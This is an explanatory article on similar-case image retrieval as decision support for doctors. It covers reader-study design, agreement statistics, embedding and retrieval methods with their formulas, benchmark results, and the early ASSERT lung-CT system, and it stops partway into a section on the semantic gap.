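# Similar-case image retrieval as decision support for pathologists, dermatologists and radiologists

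## What is similar-case image retrieval?

Similar-case image retrieval software searches an archive of diagnosed cases for those that look most like the image a doctor is reading, and displays them with their diagnoses to help the doctor make a diagnosis. Researchers have built such tools since the 1990s, first for radiologists, who read X-rays and CT and MRI scans, and later for pathologists, who read tissue under the microscope, and dermatologists, who examine skin. The technical name is content-based image retrieval (CBIR), which means searching a collection by what an image looks like rather than by keywords or report text.

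### One reader and one hard case

Suppose a general radiologist reads an MRI scan and finds a mass in the orbit, the bony socket that holds the eye. Such masses are rare, and the orbit contains many kinds of tissue in a small space, so the list of possible diseases is long. Few hospitals have a specialist to ask. In *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built for this situation at the Charité hospital in Berlin.

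The radiologist scrolls to a slice where the mass shows clearly and clicks a button in the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which hospitals use to store and display scans. A web page opens with cases from 77 diseases of the eye and orbit, listed with the most similar first. The radiologist opens a few and checks whether the mass in each has an equally sharp edge, brightens in the same way after the contrast injection, and sits in the same part of the eye socket. The radiologist then decides on a diagnosis, which may differ from the one at the top of the list.

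The slice that the radiologist submitted is the query image, the new, undiagnosed image for which similar cases are sought. The Berlin tool searches with the whole slice, but many others require the reader to mark a region of interest (ROI) to search for. *Visual Search in Radiology Archives and the Open-Access Medical Literature* (Markonis, Donner and colleagues, 2013) describes a prototype of this type from KHRESMOI, a European research project. The reader marks the abnormality, and the software computes the visual characteristics of that patch and returns a ranked list of scans of the same body part that contain similar patches. The reader can open any case at full size, with the matching area highlighted, and read the report that a colleague wrote at the time. Marking a region is useful because most of a scan is normal anatomy, and two heads can look very alike even when the tumours in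 them look different.

Newer tools compare images using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent each image. With any method, the results can be no better than the reference archive, the collection of diagnosed cases that the tool searches. Those diagnoses need to be confirmed by tissue examination, follow-up or an expert board. Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mind the gap* that without a confirmed diagnosis, even the most similar case can mislead. If the archive held only the opinions that earlier radiologists formed from the same kind of scan, a search would return their wrong diagnoses along with the right ones, and the user would have no way to tell them apart on the screen.

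### What readers do without it

Doctors looked for similar cases long before software could do it for them. For *A survey on visual information search behavior and requirements of radiologists*, Markonis, Holzer and colleagues watched radiologists at work and then questioned 34 of them, mostly from Vienna and Geneva, around 2012. When radiologists recognised an abnormality, they named it, listed the alternatives and moved on. When they did not, they commonly asked an experienced colleague, and often went on to books, journals and the internet. Many also kept private collections of interesting images on their own computers. They estimated that about a quarter of their image searches failed, usually because the disease was rare, and that they gave up after about ten minutes.

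The sources have improved since. Radiopaedia is a free website that its users write. STATdx is a subscription service with articles on more than 4,600 diagnoses and over 200,000 images. When the radiologists in the Berlin study worked without the retrieval tool, they opened Radiopaedia in 60% of readings, Google in 38%, STATdx in 9% and the literature database PubMed in 7%. Search engines built on language models are a newer option, which nine radiology residents tried on difficult brain scans in *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis* (2025).

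To use most of these sources, a doctor needs a word to search for. Santos, Ferreira Júnior and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer-aided diagnosis, and radiomics*, give two typical searches by a doctor in doubt, "lung nodule on chest CT" and "pulmonary hamartoma". The first fits a great many diseases, while the second names a particular benign tumour, which the doctor must already suspect. Neither search suits a doctor who can see a pattern but cannot name it. Woeltjen, Niehoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of an online reference system*, suspect that beginners are the most affected, because a reader who cannot even assign a tumour to a type of tissue does not know where to start in a catalogue of thousands of diagnoses.

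The hospital's own image store is even harder to search. It may hold several proven examples of the disease, but Spada and colleagues explain that its search function relies on the text of radiology reports, which are often incomplete or inconsistent. A search for "lymphoma" will find reports that say "no sign of lymphoma" or "lymphoma?" and miss those that describe the same appearance in other words. Searching by image doesn't require the name of the disease, and the results can provide it. In *Testing of the assisting software for radiologists analysing head CT images* (2017), two radiologists worked on cases that juniors would normally have taken to a senior colleague. Image search found at least some relevant examples, and the radiologists could then continue with a text search.

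### Evidence and verdicts

Most diagnostic AI instead uses a classifier, a model that outputs a diagnosis, or a probability for each diagnosis, without showing cases. For the orbital mass, it might return "lymphoma, 72%". Santos and colleagues write that computer-aided diagnosis generally provides a single response, such as benign or malignant, while CBIR provides a set of cases similar to the unknown one.

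A radiologist can accept or reject a classifier's answer but has little to examine, since a percentage does not show whether the model based its answer on the tumour or on some quirk of the scanner. With retrieval, the radiologist can compare each retrieved case with the patient's scan, and might reject one because it contains calcium that the patient's tumour lacks, or another because the tumour has grown into the bone. Rejecting a bad match takes the same skill as reading the scan, which is a large part of the method's appeal to doctors, though it is more work than using a classifier's answer.

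In practice, image retrieval can resemble classification. The KHRESMOI prototype sorted the top-ranked cases by diagnosis and listed the diagnoses in decreasing order, which comes close to a classifier's output. Even a plain ranked list favours one case by putting it first. But the proportion of retrieved cases with a diagnosis is not the probability that the patient has it. If three of five retrieved cases are schwannomas (tumours of the nerve sheath), the patient does not necessarily have a 60% chance of a schwannoma, because an archive that specialists assembled will hold far more rare tumours than an ordinary clinic sees. The doctor still has to consider the patient's age and history, and how common each disease is.

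### What the three specialties look at

A CT or MRI examination is a stack of parallel greyscale slices, often hundreds. A disease shows on the scan only through the brightness, texture, shape and location of structures, and different diseases can look much the same. Interstitial lung disease (ILD), a large group of diseases that scar or inflame the lung tissue and look alike on CT, is the standard example and the one retrieval researchers have studied most. Comparing a scan side by side with proven cases helps radiologists because the differences are easier to see than to describe. What counts as similar depends on the question, though. Spada and colleagues observe that the form of the lesion matters for a diagnosis, the change in its volume for a patient under treatment, and its location and urgency in an emergency.

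Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of tissue, either through a microscope or as a whole-slide image, a digital scan of an entire slide that often contains billions of pixels. They switch between low magnification, which shows the tissue's architecture, such as the arrangement of its glands, and high magnification, which shows single cells, some of them dividing. In *Building SMILY, a Human-Centric, Similar-Image Search Tool for Pathology*, Hegde and Cai (2019) describe the recurring question as "What is this feature that I'm seeing?" Resemblance matters especially in pathology because pathologists define many cancers, and their grades, largely by how the tissue looks. But two samples can have glands of the same shape and still differ in grade. Confirming the diagnoses in an archive is also harder for pathology than for radiology. A pathologist can check a radiologist's diagnosis by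 examining the tissue, but an archive of slides must rely on expert panels, further laboratory tests or the later course of the disease.

Dermatologists see diseased skin directly and in colour. For a suspicious mole they often use a dermatoscope, a hand-held magnifier with its own light that shows structures just beneath the surface, such as pigment networks, dots, streaks and fine blood vessels. An early melanoma and a harmless mole may differ in only a few of these details. Dermatologists learn to tell them apart by seeing many examples, and a retrieval tool offers more examples when they are unsure. However, skin photographs are less uniform than CT scans. Lighting, distance and the patient's skin colour all change how redness and pigment appear, so a search can match images on these features instead of the disease. The diagnoses attached to the images are also not equally certain, because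 a pathologist examines the lesions that are cut out, while harmless-looking ones are often left in place and labelled only on the basis of follow-up or expert agreement.

### How researchers test such a tool

A search engine can return excellent matches without improving the doctor's diagnosis. Researchers test whether it helps by running a reader study, an experiment in which doctors diagnose the same kind of cases with and without the tool. In the fullest version, which *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (2014) calls fully crossed, every reader interprets every case. If each reader does so both with and without the tool, the comparison is paired, so differences in the readers' skill and the cases' difficulty cancel out.

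The weakness of a paired design is that a doctor who sees an odd tumour a second time may recognise it. A crossover design addresses this by having each reader read all the cases twice, with the tool for half of them in the first session and for the other half in the second. A gap between the sessions, called a washout period, gives readers time to forget the cases. Any benefit from practice or recall then applies to readings both with and without the tool. If everyone instead reads first without the tool and later with it, any gain from the second look counts in the tool's favour. This fault is common. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, found 68 experiments in two radiology journals in which memory could have distorted the result. Only 22 deliberately alternated the order between readers, and 14 gave every reader the same order.

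Nobody has settled how long the washout should last. The median in Haygood and colleagues' sample was 14 days. They cite one experiment in which two days was too short and another in which readers had no conscious memory of the images after 50 days. Nuutinen and Leskelä (2023), in *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, cite a recommendation of at least two weeks but add that readers may gain experience or change their criteria during a long gap. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, report washouts from one week to six months among 34 studies of AI in cancer imaging, four of which had no washout.

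Some studies deliberately omit the washout period. Woeltjen and colleagues had radiologists diagnose each scan unaided and then immediately revise the answer with STATdx open. This resembles real work, and remembering the case isn't a problem, but the aided answer always benefits from extra time with the scan. The Berlin study instead gave each reader different cases with and without the tool. No one sees a case twice in this design, but the researchers have to make sure that neither condition gets the easier cases. What readers may consult when they don't have the tool matters just as much. Allowing them nothing sets a lower bar for the tool than allowing them Radiopaedia, and studies have done both.

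The main outcome is accuracy, the share of cases in which the reader's diagnosis matches the confirmed one. Studies need a rule for what counts as a match. Woeltjen and colleagues scored the first diagnosis separately from the two alternatives a reader could add. Rumberger and colleagues asked a specialist to accept any diagnosis that would have led to the right treatment, without telling the specialist which answers came from readings with the tool. Researchers also time the readings and ask how sure the reader is, usually on a four- or five-point scale. Confidence should be reported separately from accuracy because a reader can become surer without being right more often.

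Most of these studies are small; the median in the review by Zhao and colleagues was between five and six readers. If ten readers each read the same 50 cases, they produce 500 readings, but these are not independent, because one careless reader affects 50 of them and one baffling case affects ten. For the result to hold for other doctors and patients, the analysis has to account for variation among readers and among cases together, as *Reader Study Designs and Analysis* (Gallas, 2022), a tutorial for the US Food and Drug Administration, explains.

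Some studies also ask whether a tool brings readers closer to one another. The raw percentage of matching answers flatters them, because two people who guess will sometimes coincide. The usual remedy is kappa, a measure of agreement between readers beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a 2025 guide for researchers, gives the general formula:

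κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed proportion of agreement and p_e is the proportion expected by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) describes the fraction as the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the readers achieved.

For example, two radiologists might sort 100 masses into benign and malignant, each calling 30 malignant. If they both call the same 20 malignant and the same 60 benign, p_o is 0.80. By chance, both would say "malignant" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and "benign" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so p_e is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

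If each radiologist instead calls only 10 masses malignant, and never the same ones, they still agree on 80 of the 100, all of which they both call benign. But chance agreement rises to 0.82, so kappa falls to −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the readings are correct, so two readers who make the same mistakes in every case have a kappa of 1.

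## How does a computer find the cases most like a new image?

Most current retrieval tools crop the part of the image to search for, turn the crop into an embedding, compare this embedding with those of the archive cases, rank the cases by closeness and display the first few.

### From a marked region to a ranked list

*Impact of a content-based image retrieval system on the interpretation* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022) describes a lung CT tool from the Medical University of Vienna and the company contextflow. The radiologist draws a rectangle of any size on one slice, usually on or around an area of lung that looks abnormal. A convolutional neural network, which runs many small filters over an image to pick up edges, textures and larger shapes, converts the rectangle into an embedding, which works like map coordinates but in many dimensions. The developers had already run the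 network over 6,542 lung CTs and stored the embeddings of more than five billion patches. The tool finds the rectangle's nearest neighbours, the stored patches whose embeddings are closest to its own, and shows the scans they came from.

Tools also differ in what they show on the screen. The Vienna tool first estimates which three of 19 lung patterns best fit the rectangle, then shows the closest cases for each. The patterns include honeycombing (clusters of small cysts with thick walls) and ground-glass opacity (a haze through which the blood vessels remain visible). The tool also maps where a pattern occurs in the patient's lungs and lists diseases that can cause the main pattern, with links to Radiopaedia. The Berlin orbital tool arranges its results by disease, without using patterns.

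### Measuring closeness

Real embeddings are long lists of numbers. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public image models whose embeddings held between 512 and 1,536 numbers. A single number usually has no meaning a doctor could name. Only the position as a whole matters, and two formulas are commonly used to compare positions.

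Cosine similarity measures whether two embeddings, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …]

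Suppose that embeddings had only three numbers and that the query image's were (0.8, 0.6, 0). For an archive case at (0.6, 0.8, 0), the cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. No division is necessary because both embeddings have length 1. Two further cases complete the archive:

| Archive case | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
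| B | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| C | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 1.13 |

Both measures rank the cases in the order A, B, C. The two rankings always match when the embeddings have length 1, because the squared distance then equals 2 − 2 × cosine. With other lengths the rankings can differ. If case A's numbers were twice as large, its cosine would still be 0.96, but its distance would grow to 1.08 and it would fall behind case B. To avoid this, Denner, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval in Radiology*, scaled every embedding to length 1 before storing it.

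A cosine of 0.96 means only that case A is closer to the new image than the other cases are, not that there is a 96% chance of the same disease. Some case will rank first even if nothing in the archive resembles the patient's image.

CT and MRI scans raise another difficulty, since many networks accept only single slices. Khun Jush, Vogler and colleagues (2024), in *Content-Based Image Retrieval for Multi-Class Volumetric Radiology Images*, embedded each slice separately. For every slice of the query scan, their software finds the closest slice in the archive and notes which scan it belongs to. The scan with the most hits wins. Khun Jush, Vogler and Lenga (2025), in *Content-Based 3D Image Retrieval and a ColBERT-Inspired Re-ranking for Tumor Flagging*, added a second pass over the 20 best scans, using a method from text search:

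score(V) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, vⱼ)

For each slice qᵢ of the query, the software finds the slice vⱼ in the candidate scan V that matches it best, then adds up the similarity scores of these best matches. A scan scores well only if it has a good match for most of the query's slices. A similar problem arises in pathology, where software has to cut whole-slide images into small tiles.

### How a network learns its distances

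The formulas are simple, and which cases the computer retrieves depends almost entirely on where the network places the images. Early systems used hand-designed measurements of texture and shape instead of a network. These left a wide semantic gap, the difference between the visual features a computer compares and the medical meaning an expert sees. A neural network learns its own features from examples, and developers can train it in several ways.

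Reusing a classifier takes the least work. Before a classifier outputs a diagnosis, its later layers reduce the image to a list of numbers, and developers can keep this list to compare images and discard the diagnosis. But a classifier only has to separate its classes. One trained to tell pneumonia from healthy lung doesn't have to give two similar pneumonias similar numbers. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found signs of this when they trained pairs of networks on the same chest X-rays and labels, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. The two networks in a pair shared 6% to 10% of an image's nearest neighbours, compared with 41% to 80% for pairs trained without disease labels.

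Metric learning trains the distances directly. Rumberger and colleagues used an objective called ArcFace for the Berlin tool. It gives each disease a direction of its own in the embedding space and trains the network to turn each image towards the direction of its disease. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is for one image:

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_(j≠y) e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

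θ_y is the angle between the image and its correct disease y, θ_j is the angle to another disease j, and s is a constant that magnifies the differences. The margin m makes the task deliberately harder. Suppose an image of a schwannoma lies 30° from the schwannoma direction and 40° from the lymphoma direction. An ordinary classifier would already have the right answer. With a margin of 29°, ArcFace treats the first angle as 59°, so lymphoma appears closer and the network has to keep improving. Over many images, this produces tight clusters with gaps between them. But the method needs a confirmed diagnosis for every training image, and orbital diseases are rare.

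Self-supervised training needs no diagnoses. The Berlin network began with DINOv2, a self-supervised method in which two copies of a network receive different crops of the same picture. The student copy learns to match the output of the teacher copy, whose settings are a running average of the student's. The network learns to ignore changes that leave the content the same. DINOv2's developers trained it on 142 million everyday images. Rumberger and colleagues continued the training on public radiology images, then applied ArcFace to their own labelled cases. This order makes sense because self-supervision can use any number of unlabelled scans but cannot teach a network which small differences matter to a doctor.

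The remaining approach uses the text that comes with medical images. CLIP, the best-known method, trains an image network and a text network together so that each picture's embedding lies close to that of its own caption. In a batch of N pairs, S_ij is the similarity between image i and text j, and the loss for image i is:

L_i = −log [ e^(S_ii) / Σ_j e^(S_ij) ]

Training therefore raises the similarity of each image to its own text and lowers its similarity to all the other texts. This is a problem in medicine because two patients with the same pneumonia may have nearly identical reports, yet the loss lowers the similarity between each patient's image and the other's report. *RadIR* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing the reports first and leaving a pair out of the loss if its reports are very alike.

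RadIR also uses the reports to teach similarity between images, with what researchers call a triplet loss:

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

If the report for image a is more similar to the report for image p than to the report for image n, the network is trained to place a closer to p than to n by at least the margin m. Zhang and colleagues computed over 132 billion similarities from reports, far more than radiologists could judge by hand. They assume that each report faithfully describes the important findings. If a radiologist leaves a finding out, the report can't train the network to detect it.

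Citations between case reports are another source of examples, because doctors who publish an unusual case often cite earlier reports of similar patients. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (Shmueli, Bressem and Hope, 2026) describes 86,144 image pairs collected this way. The researchers used language models to read linked reports and match figures that show the same kind of abnormality in the same part of the body. A medical physicist and a resident physician checked 163 of the pairs and accepted 90%. Training on the pairs improved BiomedCLIP, a network that had already learned from 15 million captioned biomedical images. For one CT image of a splenic artery aneurysm, a bulge in the vessel that supplies the spleen, the matching image rose from 29th place to first among 7,844 candidates.

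### Searching five billion patches

The most accurate search compares the query with every stored embedding. Khun Jush and colleagues call this a flat index, and it works well for small archives. With five billion patches and, say, 500 numbers in each embedding, a single search would take 2.5 trillion multiplications, which is too slow for a radiologist to use while reading a scan.

The Vienna tool answers within a second because its developers sorted the patches in advance. They built a separate index for each lung pattern and divided it at two levels, so the software first finds the coarse area of the embedding space and then the fine area within it. If an index split five billion patches evenly into 1,000 coarse areas and each of these into 1,000 fine ones, a search would check 2,000 areas and then about 5,000 patches, instead of all five billion.

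Engineers call this kind of shortcut approximate search because it can miss a true nearest neighbour just across a boundary. The Vienna design searches only the three patterns that the network ranks as most likely, so it will also miss the best matches if all three are wrong.

Khun Jush and colleagues had a smaller archive of about 290,000 slices and chose a different index, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). It links each embedding to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the query. In their earlier tests, HNSW was faster than an alternative that sorts similar embeddings into shared buckets and found about as many of the right images.

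### Scoring the results

Developers usually judge a search by whether the retrieved cases have the same diagnosis as the query. Precision at k, or P@k, is the share of the first k results that do:

P@k = (number of relevant cases among the first k) / k

Suppose the patient has a schwannoma and the tool returns, in order, a schwannoma, a lymphoma, a schwannoma, a metastasis and a cyst. P@1 is 1, P@3 is 0.67 and P@5 is 0.4. Researchers average the score over many queries. The choice of k affects the score because a system's first one or two results are its closest matches. For this reason, *Self-Supervised Text-Vision Alignment for Automated Brain MRI Abnormality Detection*, a study of brain MRI search, reports precision over the first 15 results.

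A majority vote takes the most common diagnosis in the list as the answer. In the example, that is schwannoma, with two of the five cases. If the other three cases had all been lymphomas, P@5 would still be 0.4, but the vote would give lymphoma. The vote measures how well a system would work as a classifier. It is a weaker measure of how much the system might help a doctor, because a doctor can recognise the right case even when it is outnumbered.

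Neither score allows for partial relevance. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) does, and it also gives more weight to cases near the top:

DCG@k = Σᵢ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), summed over the first k ranks

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the ideal order)

relᵢ is the relevance of the case at rank i. If three retrieved cases have relevances of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, the DCG is 0.9 + 0.13 + 0.30 = 1.33. If these are the only cases in the archive, the ideal order would give 1.38, so the nDCG is 0.96 even though the second and third cases are the wrong way round. High values are therefore easy to reach. On chest X-rays, RadIR had an nDCG of 68% over the first five results, but its recall over the same five, which counts only images whose reports were almost identical to the query's, was 5%.

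Any retrieval score also needs to be compared with chance. *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* tests a chest CT model called CT-CLIP on scans from its own dataset and on scans from elsewhere. Precision was higher on the outside scans, but random retrieval would also have done better there because the mix of abnormalities was different. CT-CLIP's precision was six times that of random retrieval on its own dataset and only three times on the other.

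### When the label matches but the image doesn't help

All these scores need a definition of relevance, and a shared diagnosis is a crude one. If every patient in an archive has the same disease, even a random search would have a perfect P@5. *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval* (Choe, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used such an archive, with 600 chest CTs from 541 Korean patients with obstructive lung disease, in which damaged lungs or narrowed airways make it hard to breathe out. A useful search had to find patients with the same form of the disease.

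One system for searching lung scans used measurements instead of a neural embedding. It measured the extent of emphysema (destroyed lung tissue), the size of the holes, the thickness of the airway walls and the number of small vessels near the lung surface, then compared scans by the cosine similarity of these measurements. The queries were follow-up scans of 50 patients, taken about three years after a first scan that was in the archive. A radiologist had confirmed that nothing had visibly changed, so a good search should have found the patient's own earlier scan. That scan came first in 40% of searches and among the first three in 60%.

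Two chest radiologists then rated the five scans retrieved for each query, shown in random order, on a five-point scale. A 5 meant that all the compared features were similar, and a 4 meant that two or three were. They gave 64.8% of the scans a 4 or 5. The share fell from 81% for the system's first choice to 50% for its fifth, so the system's ranking broadly matched their ratings. The 81% somewhat overstates how well the system would do in a clinic, because the first choice was often a scan of the same patient, which would seldom happen with a new patient.

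The radiologists also differed from each other. Using the same scale on the same scans, one gave a 4 or 5 to 53.2% of them and the other to 76.4%. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for close ratings, was 0.52, which is usually considered moderate. No system can satisfy both specialists when they disagree this much about which scans are similar.

Doctors may judge resemblance by the disease they suspect as well as by what is visible. To avoid this, *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT*, which describes another lung CT search, used ratings from an experienced engineer who did not know the diagnoses. Those ratings are a purer measure of appearance, but they no longer show what a doctor would find useful. *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology* (Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) similarly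 notes that the image that looks most similar may not be the most similar in disease and severity.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested general-purpose embeddings against radiologists' judgment more directly. For each chest X-ray, two radiologists chose which of two others was clinically more similar to it. No model's choices matched theirs significantly more often than chance. The better result in the Korean study probably owes much to its measurements, which described the features the radiologists were rating. That study also tested the best matches from 600 scans, not a choice between two.

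### How well do general-purpose networks search?

To avoid training a new network for every disease, many developers start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned from a broad collection of images and can serve many purposes. Denner and colleagues tested nine such models, without further training, on 1.6 million X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 185 classes, 161 of them diseases or abnormalities. The best, BiomedCLIP, returned a first result from the right class for 59% of queries.

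This average covers classes of very different sizes, from 13 images to over 226,000. When the researchers scored each class separately and then averaged the classes, BiomedCLIP's score fell from 59% to 24%. Normal anatomy was easier to match than disease. Adding examples of a class to the archive improved retrieval until there were about 1,000 of them, far more than any hospital has of a rare tumour. A standard classifier of everyday photographs scored 54%, or 20% when averaged by class, so the choice of network made less difference than one might expect.

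The studies by Khun Jush and colleagues also show that retrieval works better for anatomy than for disease. In 2024 their system found scans containing the right organs with a recall of 1.0, meaning it missed none, for a wide range of body regions. In 2025 they tested retrieval for tumours of the colon, liver, lung and pancreas, using 601 CT scans. They reported average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant cases appear early in the list. With all four organs in one archive, the best combinations scored between 0.76 and 0.88 at finding scans with a tumour. The best scores for finding tumours of the same stage, which here depended on size, were only 0.59 to 0.67.

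No single network was best for every organ. DreamSim, trained on everyday images, scored highest for the colon and pancreas but did badly on the liver when the archive also contained other organs, where its score fell from 0.81 to 0.71. The second pass over the 20 best scans helped most with colon tumours but made DreamSim's liver results worse. *Benchmarks and methods for 3D medical image retrieval* covers the same four organs and shows a similar drop. After further training, 99% of the first three results matched on whether a lesion was present, but only 72% matched on the lesion's group.

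Shmueli and colleagues asked a radiologist to check the results their improved network returned for 17 heart and blood vessel CTs, each submitted with a short description of the finding. The first five results always included a CT of the correct body part, and they included the correct diagnosis for 12 of the 17.

### One distance for several kinds of similarity

These results occur because an embedding represents the body part, the scanner, the view, the patient's build and the disease all at once, and a single distance adds up the differences in all of them. A small nodule that matters to the radiologist may therefore hardly change the total. Spada and colleagues criticise current systems for merging everything into one measure, whatever the radiologist's task.

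The mixture also varies from one network to another. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared the ten nearest neighbours that 18 public models found for the same chest X-rays. On average, two models shared fewer than one of the ten, compared with three for tissue samples. Agreement on a chest X-ray depended more on its source dataset and the direction of the view than on the findings in it. A hospital that updates its network could find that the same query brings up almost entirely different cases. These may still be good matches, since a large archive may contain dozens that are equally good.

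Cropping to a region of interest removes some irrelevant differences. The user can also specify what should be similar, which some pathology tools allow with sliders. RadIR accepts the name of a body part with the image. In such searches of chest CT scans, it had a correct match among the first five results 66% of the time, compared with 54% for CT-CLIP, which could only compare whole scans. The gain was greatest for organs that reports seldom mention. For the pancreas, RadIR scored 62% and CT-CLIP 38%, while for bone the scores were 61% and 56%. The comparison favours RadIR because the same measure of similarity between reports determined both its training examples and the correct answers in the test.

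*A Vision–language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, extended the idea to named findings and diseases. The group assembled over 690,000 images to train and test its new system, MedReCo. The most demanding test used findings that look alike in the same part of the body, such as hydronephrosis (a kidney swollen with urine) and harmless cysts beside the kidney's drainage system. MedReCo's first result showed the right finding more often than the best earlier model's in all six groups of look-alikes, by 8.6 percentage points on average and by 17.2 for the kidney. In one example, given an image of a widened aorta, the earlier model returned a similar-looking chest with small lymph nodes and a normal aorta, while MedReCo returned one with an aorta widened to about the same degree.

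MedReCo requires the user to enter a word, however, and a major attraction of searching by image was that it didn't require one. Naming a finding is easier than naming a disease, and a radiologist who sees a swollen kidney can type "hydronephrosis" without knowing the cause. But a radiologist who mistakes the swelling for a cyst would type "cyst" and get cases that match that word but show the wrong finding.

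## How did early radiology systems define similarity, and did they help?

Early radiology systems compared images using hand-designed measurements, mostly of brightness, texture and shape. The images they matched often didn't look alike to doctors, so some researchers later asked radiologists to rate the similarity of image pairs and trained software to predict those ratings.

### ASSERT and the outlined lung

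In the late 1990s, engineers at Purdue University and radiologists in Indiana and Wisconsin built ASSERT (Automatic Search and Selection Engine with Retrieval Tools), which searched high-resolution CT images of the lung. Purdue University's *Content-Based Image Retrieval from large Medical Image Databases* explains that physicians could easily see the diseased area of the lung but had trouble naming the disease. Software could not find the area reliably because diseased lung often has no sharp edge separating it from healthy lung. The physician therefore outlined the abnormal area, which took a few seconds, and the computer compared it with images in the database.

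Brodley, Kak and colleagues (1999), in *Content-Based Retrieval from Medical Image Databases*, describe 125 measurements that ASSERT could make. Some captured the brightness, shape and edges of the outlined area. Others compared it with the rest of the lung or gave its distance from a landmark such as the lung's outer boundary, because physicians use location as a clue to the disease. For texture, the software built a co-occurrence matrix, a table P(i, j) of how often a pixel of grey level i lies next to one of grey level j, as a share of all neighbouring pairs. One of the measures it took from this table was contrast:

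contrast = Σᵢ Σⱼ (i − j)² P(i, j)

The pixel rows 0 0 4 4 and 0 4 0 4 have the same number of dark and bright pixels, and so the same average brightness. In the first row, only one of the three neighbouring pairs differs, so the contrast is 16/3 (about 5.3). In the second, all three pairs differ, so the contrast is 16. Contrast can therefore separate a smooth area with one edge from a finely speckled area even when their average brightness is the same.

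Only a few of the 125 measurements are useful for any one organ. A selection program started with the measurement that best predicted the disease, then kept adding whichever one improved the prediction most. ASSERT ranked the archived images by Euclidean distance, using only the selected measurements.

The archive in 1999 held 312 images from 62 patients, with 518 outlined regions and seven diseases. For each region, Brodley and colleagues retrieved the four nearest regions from other patients. When the search used measurements of the outlined area, 72% of the results showed the same disease as the query, compared with 51% when it used measurements of the whole lung. A random draw would have scored about 40%, because 314 of the 518 regions showed centrilobular emphysema, a common form of lung destruction in smokers. The whole-lung search was thus only a little better than chance, and most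 of ASSERT's advantage came from the physician's outline. Making the outline 50% larger or smaller changed classification accuracy by less than three percentage points, so it didn't have to be exact.

Two patients with the same disease can have very different scans, for instance if one has it mildly and the other severely. Brodley and colleagues therefore gave ASSERT a two-step search. It first predicted the disease, then searched only among images of that disease, using measurements chosen to separate its visual subtypes. The team's lung specialist judged the results for 27 queries without knowing which method had produced them, and accepted 91% of the two-step results as similar, compared with 39% for an ordinary search.

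That comparison is biased toward the two-step method. To isolate the effect of the second step, the researchers supplied the correct disease for each query instead of letting the software predict it. The two-step search could then return only images with the right diagnosis, while the ordinary search could return images of any disease. In practice, a wrong prediction would confine the search to the wrong disease. ASSERT's predictions were right 93% of the time overall, but much less often for the rarer diseases. As a safeguard, the software searched the whole archive again if the physician approved fewer than two of the four results.

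Images with the same diagnosis as the query did not always look similar to the specialist either. One query showed sarcoidosis, in which clumps of inflammatory cells form in the lungs. The two-step search returned four images of sarcoidosis, and the specialist strongly disagreed that any of them resembled the query.

### The first test with physicians

In 2003, Alex Aisen, a radiologist on the ASSERT team, and colleagues published the system's first trial with readers in *Radiology*. Eleven physicians diagnosed a set of images with and without the system. According to Purdue University, they doubled their accuracy with it. Müller, Michoux and colleagues reported in their 2004 survey, *A Review of Content–Based Image Retrieval Systems in Medical Applications*, that the improvement was significant even for senior radiologists. They knew of no other published study of how image retrieval affects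 diagnosis.

Doubling is a very large effect, but accuracy can only double if it starts at 50% or lower, so the physicians must have been wrong on at least half of the images without help. A tool has much more room to help on such cases than on a normal day's scans. ASSERT's archive also concentrated on emphysema-type diseases, and an expert radiologist had picked representative images of each, whereas a clinic also sees patients whose disease is not in the archive.

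### Same texture, different disease

ASSERT worked as well as it did partly because lung diseases change the lung's texture, which a computer can measure. But texture and disease don't always correspond. This mismatch is the semantic gap, a term Müller and colleagues take from a 2000 survey by Arnold Smeulders and colleagues.

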